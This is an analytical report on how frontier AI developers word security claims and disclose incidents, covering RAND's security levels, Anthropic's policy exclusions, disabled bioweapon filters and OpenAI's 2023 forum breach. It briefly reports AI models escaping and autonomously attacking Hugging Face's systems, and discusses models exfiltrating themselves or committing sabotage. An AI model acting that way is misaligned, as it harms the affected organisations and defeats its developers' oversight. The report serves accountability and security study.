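# Public security claims and incident disclosure by frontier AI developers

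## What AI developers protect, from whom, and whom they tell

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They hold things that other people would like to steal. Security claims are their public statements about how well they protect these things or whether anyone has got past the protection. Outsiders have few ways to check these claims, and the developers decide which break-ins to report, with few legal limits. Most of what the public knows about their security therefore comes from the companies themselves, journalists, or people who have worked there.

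### Three things worth stealing

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are very expensive to produce but cheap to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who copies the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense, but still needs hardware and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training. RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal the architecture.

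Once a copy of a model's weights leaks, the developer can no longer monitor how people use it, refuse dangerous requests or recover the copy. This happened to Meta in March 2023, when the weights of LLaMA, a language model it had offered only to approved researchers, appeared on the open internet. The developer loses its investment, but the people most at risk from misuse may never have dealt with the company.

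Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how models are designed and trained. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, calls them "algorithmic insights" and includes new architectures, ways of cleaning data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and techniques for running it more cheaply. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing when they are being transferred, but an algorithmic secret can fit into a few sentences. Such secrets are also spread across code, slides, chat messages and the memories of many employees.

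A thief can use stolen weights at once, whereas a stolen training method is of little use without chips, data and engineers. A well-equipped rival, however, can apply the method to every model it trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve each later model of their own. Such a theft first reduces the developer's lead over its competitors and, if the thief is a foreign state, any lead the developer's country has. The best-known real case occurred in 2023, when an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work.

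The third asset is customer data, which include what people type into a model, the files they upload, and their names and account details. People whose data are stolen can complain, sue or leave. In November 2025 OpenAI told users of its API that an attacker had copied records containing names and email addresses from Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI used. The incident did not put weights or research at risk. A developer that loses customer data can, at least in principle, identify and notify the people affected, but it can't do the same for stolen weights because the people a misused model might harm are not known in advance. A developer could therefore send regular notices about customer data while disclosing nothing about the other two assets.

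### From the lone hacker to the state

Calling a system secure means little without saying which attackers it can stop. The usual standard is the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND proposed in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop, and RAND measured each kind of attacker by its people, time and money.

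| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, company insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations of leading state services | 100, across several trades | A year | $10 million |
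| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The figures describe a single operation, but according to RAND the top states can mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, with legal cover and access to communications networks that no criminal group has. Insiders don't fit the scale well, because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has inside access. RAND put the two together at SL3 only because stopping either costs about the same. A company can therefore truthfully report SL2 without claiming any protection against its own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

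The definition of SL5 is also more tentative than those of the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers or most of them, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the top operations. RAND also gave each level a benchmark, a list of the measures that experts considered the minimum. The benchmarks require two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, all weights except those in production use must also be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

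The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. At the top of the scale, some held that the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND offered the benchmarks as information, not as a certification standard. A company that has implemented every measure on the SL4 list has done what a group of informed people guessed, with considerable disagreement, would be needed. That is useful to know, but it is weaker than evidence that a state service has tried and failed to get past the measures.

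RAND has extended the scale since 2024 without redefining its levels. On 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a report that applies the same five attacker classes and five levels to algorithmic secrets. They distinguish weight security levels from insight security levels and say that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its secrets. A claim that a company "meets SL4" is therefore now incomplete unless it specifies the asset. Their experts also judged several routes to algorithmic secrets feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Among these routes are exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, which depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

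Two 2026 publications set out what the levels require in practice. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, lists 262 controls for the third level, adapted from a catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a company could introduce step by step within six to twelve months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the top level. It is a preliminary draft, published in March on behalf of a non-profit task force whose contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, and is meant to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It keeps RAND's strongest attacker but adds to the list of things to protect research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model. It also treats a misbehaving AI model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider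 threat, though this first version contains no measures specific to it. Because SL5 is still a target two or three years away, a developer that claims today to withstand the best-resourced state services would need unusually good evidence.

### Whom a developer tells

Developers give different information to different audiences. The public gets blog posts, safety policies and system cards (documents released with a new model that describe its abilities and risks). Customers get contract terms, auditors' certificates and, if an incident involves their data, a direct notice. A privately held company can brief its investors confidentially, while a publicly traded company files statements that anyone can read. Regulators receive reports required by statute, police receive criminal complaints, and legislators receive testimony at hearings or written answers to their letters.

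Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a page the company last updated on 23 July 2026, shows how one developer sorts this out:

- For the public it publishes a system card with each new model family, and every three to six months a Risk Report, which also goes to its board and is open to review by outside parties.
- For customers it posts the findings of independent security assessors on a separate site, the Trust Center, and promises in its terms to treat their content as confidential.
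- For regulators it has a Frontier Compliance Framework, also public, which covers the protection of weights and the response to safety incidents and serves as its compliance document under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.
- Government bodies in Britain and the United States test its models.

Nearly all of this material describes protections, and the company decides when to publish most of it. Anthropic's page describes two-party controls on its models, which prevent one person acting alone from accessing them. The page does not list break-ins or count attempts to get around those controls. This is common practice and doesn't reflect badly on Anthropic in particular, but it means that a long and informative security page can omit what has gone wrong.

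The public often learns of an incident from someone other than the developer. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI said days later that its own models had carried out the attack.

### Incidents, disclosure and the four dates

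A security incident is an event in which a person, or software acting on its own, gained access, took data or acted on a system without permission. The intruder at Hugging Face was software of this kind. Permission to access information does not cover every use of it, so an engineer who is allowed to read a training recipe but passes it to a rival has caused an incident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same distinction. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and finding one is not an incident if nobody has used it.

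Disclosure means a developer telling someone outside the company about an incident. This covers both informing only the police and publishing a full report, so an account of a disclosure is incomplete unless it includes who was told. Security specialists also use the word for outsiders telling a company about flaws they have found, which Anthropic's "Responsible Disclosure Policy" invites them to do. The public can also learn of an incident that the developer has not disclosed, for example if a former employee talks to a newspaper.

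Four dates describe the course of an incident: when it happened, when the company discovered it, when affected parties or officials were told, and when the public learned of it. In an invented example, an intruder copies research notes and some customer records from a developer called Northlight on 3 March. On 20 May an engineer traces odd log entries to the intrusion. On 10 June Northlight writes to the affected customers and a regulator about the records but not the notes. The following 2 February a newspaper reports the full incident, including the theft of the notes.

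The eleven weeks before Northlight discovered the theft reflect how well it monitors its own systems. It spent the next three weeks partly on investigation and partly on legal work. The last interval, nearly eight months, was mostly Northlight's choice, and it would have been longer if nobody had talked. Northlight could honestly have said on 1 April that it knew of no theft, but by July that statement would have been a lie.

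Real intervals can be much longer. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent, state-sponsored attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed added that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Those attacks have no fourth date, and some may have no second date either. Public lists of incidents therefore over-represent less skilled attackers and victims who disclose. A company with a short list may have strong defences, poor detection or a practice of not disclosing incidents.

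Developers have legitimate reasons for saying little about their security. A detailed account of a company's defences helps attackers, and RAND accepts that companies hold information they cannot responsibly share. It also argues that when a company's security matters to people far beyond its shareholders, officials and other outsiders need some common understanding of how its measures translate into actual protection. At present, those outsiders rely mainly on the companies' own descriptions of their defences and on the incidents that have become public. Can they tell from what the companies say how secure they are?

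## What a security claim asserts

How much outsiders can learn from a developer's security statement depends on what would make it false. A company may promise to build stronger defences and say on the same web page that nobody has broken in. If a theft came to light the next day, the claim that nobody had broken in would be false, but the company could still keep its promise.

### Five forms of claim

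Security claims come in five forms: a promise of future work, a list of controls, an attestation that the developer has reached a named level, a denial, and a judgement that a risk is low.

Much of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public page of dated goals that the company revised on 19 October 2026, consists of promises. One is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Readers can't show that a promise is false when it is published, but they can later check whether the company kept it. A promise to build a protection also implies that the company doesn't yet have all of it.

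A list of controls describes protections that already exist. For example, Anthropic has a two-party rule for access to its models and, according to the roadmap, now signs all its internal token traffic, which means attaching a cryptographic mark that makes tampering detectable. An auditor can check each item, and the list is false if any control is missing or broken. The list does not cover whether the controls together would stop any particular attacker.

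A developer that attests to meeting SL3 on RAND's scale, or a level on its own scale, claims that its controls together protect against a certain kind of attacker. This makes an attestation more useful to outsiders than a list of controls, but also harder to check, because the controls may all be in place and still not provide that protection. The attestation's meaning depends on the document that defines the level, and a developer that wrote the document can also change it.

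When a company says "We have no evidence of theft," it is describing what it has found, so the value of the denial depends on how well it looked. "Nobody has stolen our weights" is a stronger claim, because an undetected theft would make it false. A company can also deny only that an incident influenced a particular decision, which leaves open whether the incident happened.

A judgement that risk is low combines the chance of something going wrong with the harm that would follow. A developer with modest defences can honestly call the risk low if it thinks a thief could do little damage with the model. In the roadmap, Anthropic puts the risk of its models carrying out catastrophic sabotage at "very low (though not negligible)". An outsider needs the reasoning behind a judgement like that, as well as the facts, to dispute it.

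### Five questions to put to a claim

A reader can assess any security claim by asking which asset it concerns, which attacker the developer has in mind, what the developer excludes, when the claim was true, and who has checked it.

The first two questions follow from RAND's scale, because "level 4" alone could describe the protection of a whole company or of a single file. Exclusions need a separate question because a developer can put them outside the claim, such as in a footnote, a list of changes or the definition of an ordinary-looking word. Dates matter because a web page may stay up long after the protections it describes have changed. It also matters what an auditor checked, because confirming that a control exists does not show that it would stop a determined attacker. If the auditor's findings are confidential, the public learns little about whether the control exists or would work.

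### The ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic has made claims of all five forms, and members of its staff have publicly defended one of them, so the available material includes more than a press release.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that its ASL-3 standards were in force. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale Anthropic devised for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which explains how it manages catastrophic risks. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. It includes a deployment standard, which addresses misuse of the model, and a security standard, which addresses theft of the weights. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, accused the company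 of releasing a model it classed as risky without meeting requirements it had promised.

The security half is an attestation, and the policy behind it identifies the protected asset and the attackers better than most security pages could. The claim covers model weights, but not algorithmic secrets or customer data. The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope under the policy are hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new kinds of attack from previously unknown flaws.

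On 14 May 2025, about a week before the announcement, Anthropic changed the policy to also exclude insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders. The policy defines "sophisticated" by access, though a reader would probably take it to mean skilled. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access to them or can request it for a limited time. An engineer whose job involves those systems is therefore "sophisticated" regardless of skill. The list of attackers still includes employees, but not the ones best placed to take the weights.

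The exclusion also weakens the protection against outsiders. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion described below pointed out that criminals commonly get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If Anthropic's controls need not stop an engineer with access to the weights, it isn't obvious how they would stop a crime syndicate that has taken over the engineer's account. Controls on accounts and devices might make the takeover itself hard, but then the claim depends entirely on those controls.

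The timing suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to meet the standard as it stood at the beginning of May. Anthropic could also have examined the standard closely only when about to apply it, and decided that it required more than the risk warranted. The public wording is consistent with both explanations.

### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking the standard even in its amended form. He had sent the company roughly the same argument a month or two earlier. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, has four steps:

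1. The policy commits Anthropic to protecting its weights from corporate espionage teams, and it makes no exception for teams at companies that Anthropic does business with.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers in many regions, so copies of the weights are probably sitting in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, the company's own espionage team could have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for instance by altering access logs.
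4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights. Anthropic had itself published a paper on what a data centre would need in order to prevent this, and most of the measures in it were not standard practice.

Habryka didn't expect such a theft. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also didn't think Anthropic was reckless. He wanted to establish whether the policy meant anything, since Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers and had made no exception for those who seemed unlikely to try.

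Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka answered that Anthropic was keeping its commitment if this meant no cloud provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing, but he was sceptical because he had only Clinton's word for it. According to Habryka, Clinton then told him briefly that the 14 May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed his concern.

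The two answers are compatible, since Anthropic could apply one standard everywhere and that standard could leave out the people Habryka was worried about. But anyone who read only the first answer would have concluded that Anthropic was protected against those people.

A second Anthropic employee, whom Habryka calls Holden (presumably Holden Karnofsky), said outright that the threat was out of scope. He and Habryka then disagreed about who counts as an "insider". Holden thought it natural to include people at partner companies who have authorised access, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka reported that he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some security background, and that they took the word to mean Anthropic's staff. He estimated that the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people on their reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on Holden's.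 Holden disputed the larger figure and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

The policy defines a sophisticated insider by access to *systems that process* weights, but Holden had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. He said he didn't know, even after asking around, why the policy was worded that way. On his narrower reading, a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, and so is not excluded. Habryka concluded that Anthropic therefore had to be protected against that manager. Holden guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but said he wasn't personally confident of this.

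Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that none of its own staff can access customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The review provides some evidence, and it is the only outside check that anyone in the exchange described in detail. But it covers only one of the three providers, and Habryka's scenario involved a team free to tamper with the hardware, a kind of access he said attackers have a long record of exploiting.

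Habryka has the better case on the wording. A commitment to stop corporate espionage teams is hard to reconcile with an unstated exception for three of the world's largest technology companies, all of which train their own AI models. Neither side produced evidence that would settle whether the weights were exposed. Holden's underlying reason was that models at this level of capability are dangerous mainly in the hands of individuals or small terrorist groups, so security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers is enough. That is a sensible position, but it is a judgement that the risk is low, whereas Anthropic had published an attestation. Holden said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy, and that the level of detail in the existing one was probably a mistake.

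### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The next major version, which took effect in February 2026, contains less of that kind of detail. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says the older policy required specific protections for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped the pause as a general commitment and requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of protections it plans to build. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now promises only to make a good argument for its safety and also decides what counts as a good argument.

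In the roadmap, Anthropic still writes of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In the 2025 policy, this was a requirement that the company said it met. It is now a "goal" that the company "hope[s] and expect[s]" its measures will remain sufficient to meet, and the company adds that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The new wording is more honest about what anybody can guarantee, and it is also much harder for the company to break.

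That passage is dated 22 February 2026 and appears under a heading about "today's" protections. Its wording was unchanged in the versions of 5 May and 19 October, so by the October version the description was nearly eight months old.

The roadmap's main security goal, "leveling up across the board", is to harden Anthropic's internal systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training. In October the company added work on the physical security of data centres, because it was building more of its own and running more of its software directly on the hardware. This work relates to the weakness Habryka described, but it covers Anthropic's own buildings, not its partners'.

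The May roadmap also contained two "moonshot" projects to prepare for a future in which the world's best-resourced attackers might target the company. The first was to work out what Anthropic's research would look like under extreme security. Anthropic moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could concentrate on more ordinary hardening. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks, which RAND's benchmark for SL5 requires for most copies of the weights, would be feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, but had not concentrated on matching physical controls. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, a more hopeful position than in May. The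 second project produced a prototype for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

A prototype built to measure inconvenience does not protect model weights, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. The problem is that Anthropic sets the goals, changes the dates and decides whether it has met the goals. It records the changes openly, which makes it harder to weaken the goals unnoticed, but the public version has redactions. Only employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body with a role in the company's governance) receive the full text.

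A goal can still give outsiders a definite standard for judging a company. Anthropic had promised a method of attacking its own misuse filters that would outperform its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. In October it reported testing an automated system on eight questions against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. Anthropic assessed its own work here too, but it had named the comparison in advance and it published the score. The security goals in the table below have no equivalent comparison or score.

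| Claim | Form | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 security standard in force (May 2025) | Attestation | How many people the exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders covers |
| ASL-3 protections extend to every cloud environment (Clinton's reply, November 2025) | Attestation | Whether they would stop the cloud company's own staff |
| "Highly protected against most attackers" (dated February 2026) | Goal that Anthropic expects to keep meeting | Which attackers fall outside "most" |
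| "Leveling up across the board" by July 2027 | Promise | What class of attacker the finished work should stop |
| Automated investigation of attacks by January 2027 | Promise | How many attacks investigators miss at present |
| "Eyes on everything", central records of all critical development work, by January 2027 | Promise | Which work goes unrecorded now |

### Filters that were off for eleven months

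A developer can also make a claim in good faith and be wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, gives an example that the company found in its own systems. It involved classifiers, separate models that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. Classifiers guard against misuse rather than theft, and the failure was not a security incident because nobody had to break in. But a claim that classifiers are running has the same form as a claim that access controls on the weights are running.

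Anthropic uses outside contractors to rate its models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French account of the report, explains that Anthropic first released models with classifiers to block dangerous requests in May 2025, and that from then on the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms these contractors used. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts, so the missing alerts looked like an absence of dangerous requests. About 50,000 contractors exchanged some 133 million messages with the models under these conditions. Outside firms had recruited and vetted them, and the screening at many of these firms would not have stopped even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

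The gap in Anthropic's bioweapons filtering lasted until April 2026, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). The public learned of it in August. Anthropic then had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, search all the affected exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Human reviewers read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clear malicious use, though a handful of conversations might have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. This is decent evidence that the gap did little harm, but a working filter would have given stronger assurance. A search afterwards can't withdraw the dangerous answers it finds, and it depends on how well one model recognises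 what another should have refused.

All five questions would have helped someone reading Anthropic's statements in the meantime, especially the one about exclusions. The company's previous Risk Report appeared in February 2026, while the filters were off, and iXBT notes that it did not address the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The roadmap's description of "today's" protections dates from the same month and lists the classifiers first. For the contractors' traffic, that description had been wrong for about nine months. Whoever wrote it may not have known, because the setting that turned off the filter also turned off the alarm.

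Anthropic concluded from this that other problems of the kind, still unknown to it, were now more likely to exist. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company also revised upward its February assessment of low risk. Press accounts disagree about which assessment changed. Clubic says that Anthropic raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", while iXBT reports a similar change for the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. The filter gap is most relevant to chemical and biological risk. In the same report, Anthropic changed its threshold for biological weapons. According to iXBT, the threshold had covered models that significantly help an attacker and now covers only those that can stand in for scarce human expertise.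 A future statement that a model is below the threshold will therefore assert less than such a statement did before.

The report was also checked in part by one of the models it assessed, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to much of its internal correspondence, confidential documents and code, and asked it to review the section on misaligned models. After 24 minutes the model produced a review that described the section as honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed internally. The review also criticised one passage as more reassuring than the full record supported, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed several times, and criticised the section for omitting the most informative incident. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, which suggests it wanted more than praise. But the model is Anthropic's own product, not an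 independent auditor, and the public can't see the record it worked from.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, which it seems no outsider could have found. The report also describes an actual security incident. In April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling firm used a flaw to obtain a key to models including Mythos Preview, which was not then public. Anthropic learned of the incident from someone outside the company.

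### A delay and a denial

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back its next frontier model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation on frontier AI and describes steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The most costly was moving the start of the model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and strengthen protection against theft. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, mentions new computing systems designed to prevent theft of the model's weights.

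Amodei also said that the delay was not a response to a safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred, according to Sambad English's paraphrase. This statement is only about the cause of the delay, so it would be true whether Anthropic had no incidents in 2026 or had several and delayed training for other reasons. The incident involving the contractors' key shows that there was at least one that year. The denial also covers only "credible" concerns, which leaves out any that the company had investigated and dismissed.

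News reports changed the denial. The Associated Press, in a story WPXI published as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Amodei had ruled out a specific security "incident or concern", but left out the qualification. CNN reported that the delay was not due to a security or safety *risk*. He can't have meant that, since the purpose of the delay was to reduce such risks. Someone who read only the CNN report would have believed that Anthropic had denied much more than it had.

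The announcement also contained other kinds of claims. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company had moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The second figure could reflect a thorough search, a large backlog or both, and it doesn't show how serious the flaws were, how long they had been open or whether anyone had used them. Amodei also promised a longer delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, a condition that Johnson (2026) also highlights in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic itself decides whether that condition is met. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the essay as a whole in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier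 Essay*, observing that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good choices can make the risks very small.

There are still reasons to take the denial seriously. A six-week delay is a serious competitive disadvantage when, as Amodei says, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic had done more than issue a denial. Its shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, following a prospectus that had to describe its risks, and misleading shareholders about a theft would risk lawsuits. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who would be well placed to test such a statement. However, the news reports offer no evidence beyond Amodei's statement, and when he wrote it, the company's target date for having complete records of its critical development work was still a month away.

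## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum

The public can't yet check Amodei's denial against a fuller record. OpenAI's statements about its security in 2023 are easier to judge, because the New York Times reported on 4 July 2024 that a hacker had stolen details of the company's technology more than a year earlier. OpenAI already knew about the theft when it made some of those statements. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, also ran the story, under the headline *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

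### What the hacker took

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. According to the Times, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The hacker therefore stole algorithmic secrets, but no model weights or customer data. Executives told employees at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that they also informed the board. The executives did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

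Most of this account comes from two people who spoke to the Times anonymously. Many outlets ran the story, but they mostly repeated what those two sources said. OpenAI has confirmed part of it. A spokesperson told Jackson that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees in 2023. In that reply, the spokesperson did not say what the hacker took or whether OpenAI had contacted the FBI. The Times disclosed to its readers that it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement when it published the story, but OpenAI did not deny the theft in any of its quoted replies.

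The least certain part is how far the hacker got. The two sources could know this only from OpenAI's investigation, directly or through what executives told the staff. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* notes in passing that outsiders must assume the breach was no worse than the company told its employees. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* says that the hacker is not believed to have obtained any algorithms, while the Times reported that the hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technologies. Both can be right if ITPro meant working code and the Times meant descriptions in forum posts. The Times did not report how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or which discussions the hacker read, so an outsider can't tell whether the loss was trivial or would have saved a rival months of work.

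| Date | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Early 2023 | Two anonymous sources |
| When OpenAI discovered it | By April 2023 | Inferred from the staff meeting |
| When affected parties or officials were told | No date reported; OpenAI did not tell law enforcement | Two anonymous sources |
| When the public learned | 4 July 2024 | The New York Times |

The April meeting does not count as the third date because employees and directors are part of the company. The newspaper report came at least fourteen months after the discovery.

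OpenAI may also have had a second incident. The Times linked the forum breach to remarks by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who had sent the board a memo about weak security. In Patel's podcast interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he said that a "major security incident" occurred a few weeks after he wrote the memo. But OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had dealt with the forum breach "before he joined", according to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*. If both are right, he was describing a later incident.

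### OpenAI's reasons for silence

The two sources told the Times that executives did not disclose the breach to the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also thought that national security was not at stake, since in their view the hacker was a private person who had "no known ties" to any foreign government.

The first reason follows ordinary business practice. Customers can cancel a card if its details leak, but the public can do nothing useful with the news that someone has read OpenAI's research discussions. An announcement might also have drawn more hackers to the forum.

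Outsiders other than customers also had an interest in knowing about the breach. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January, partly for a technical lead that stolen secrets could shorten. It had no seat on OpenAI's board, so it would not have learned of the breach when OpenAI told the board, and the Times did not report whether OpenAI informed it separately. Other AI developers were likely targets for the same kind of attack and could have used a warning about how the hacker got in. Officials in Washington were deciding what to ask of AI companies and had little evidence about how well those companies kept their secrets. OpenAI could have told any of these people in confidence, without publishing anything that would help an attacker. The absence of customer data explains why OpenAI did not notify customers, but it is a poor reason for not telling other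 outsiders.

The second reason depends on knowing who the hacker was, which is often hard to establish. "No known ties" means only that OpenAI had not found any. Governments sometimes work through criminals and hired hackers, and someone acting alone can later sell what they steal to a government. OpenAI may have had strong evidence, for instance if it had identified the hacker by name. In 2024 it told Business Insider that the hacker was a private individual, but the press accounts do not give the evidence for this.

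The FBI was the agency best placed to test OpenAI's belief about the hacker, but that belief was a reason OpenAI did not involve it. The FBI can obtain records from internet and telephone companies with a court's approval, and it can compare an intrusion with others that the victim has never heard of. It also investigates hackers who have no ties to foreign governments, so a report could still have been useful even if OpenAI was right.

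If OpenAI was right that the hacker was working alone, it should have been worried about its defences. RAND's scale places a person working alone at one of its two lowest levels. If such a person could read OpenAI's research discussions, a foreign intelligence service could probably have done so too, and might have left fewer traces. According to ITPro, Aschenbrenner drew the same conclusion. A lone hacker can be lucky, and OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaw. But the identity of one intruder is weak evidence of who else could have used the same flaw, or already had.

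A better argument for treating the breach as a private matter, though not one the Times attributed to the executives, is that the AI models of 2023 may not have been dangerous enough for the theft to threaten anyone outside the company. When the Times asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, in 2024 whether her company's latest technology could be hugely harmful in someone else's hands, she answered, "No, probably not". If the theft did not threaten outsiders, the loss was mainly commercial, and companies often keep commercial losses to themselves. The argument is weaker for research methods, which a rival can use in later, more capable models. It also depends on what was in the forum posts, which only OpenAI and the hacker could know.

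### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

At about the same time, OpenAI gave a detailed public account of a different failure. According to its *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, a change the company made to its servers at 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March 2023 exposed users' data to other users through a flaw in the open-source software redis-py.

OpenAI used redis-py to fetch user information from a cache, a store of data kept ready for quick use. Its servers shared a pool of connections to the cache, each handling one request after another. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive a reply meant for someone else. Usually this only caused an error, but if the leftover data matched the expected type, the server accepted it and showed one user's information to another.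 A change made by OpenAI had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

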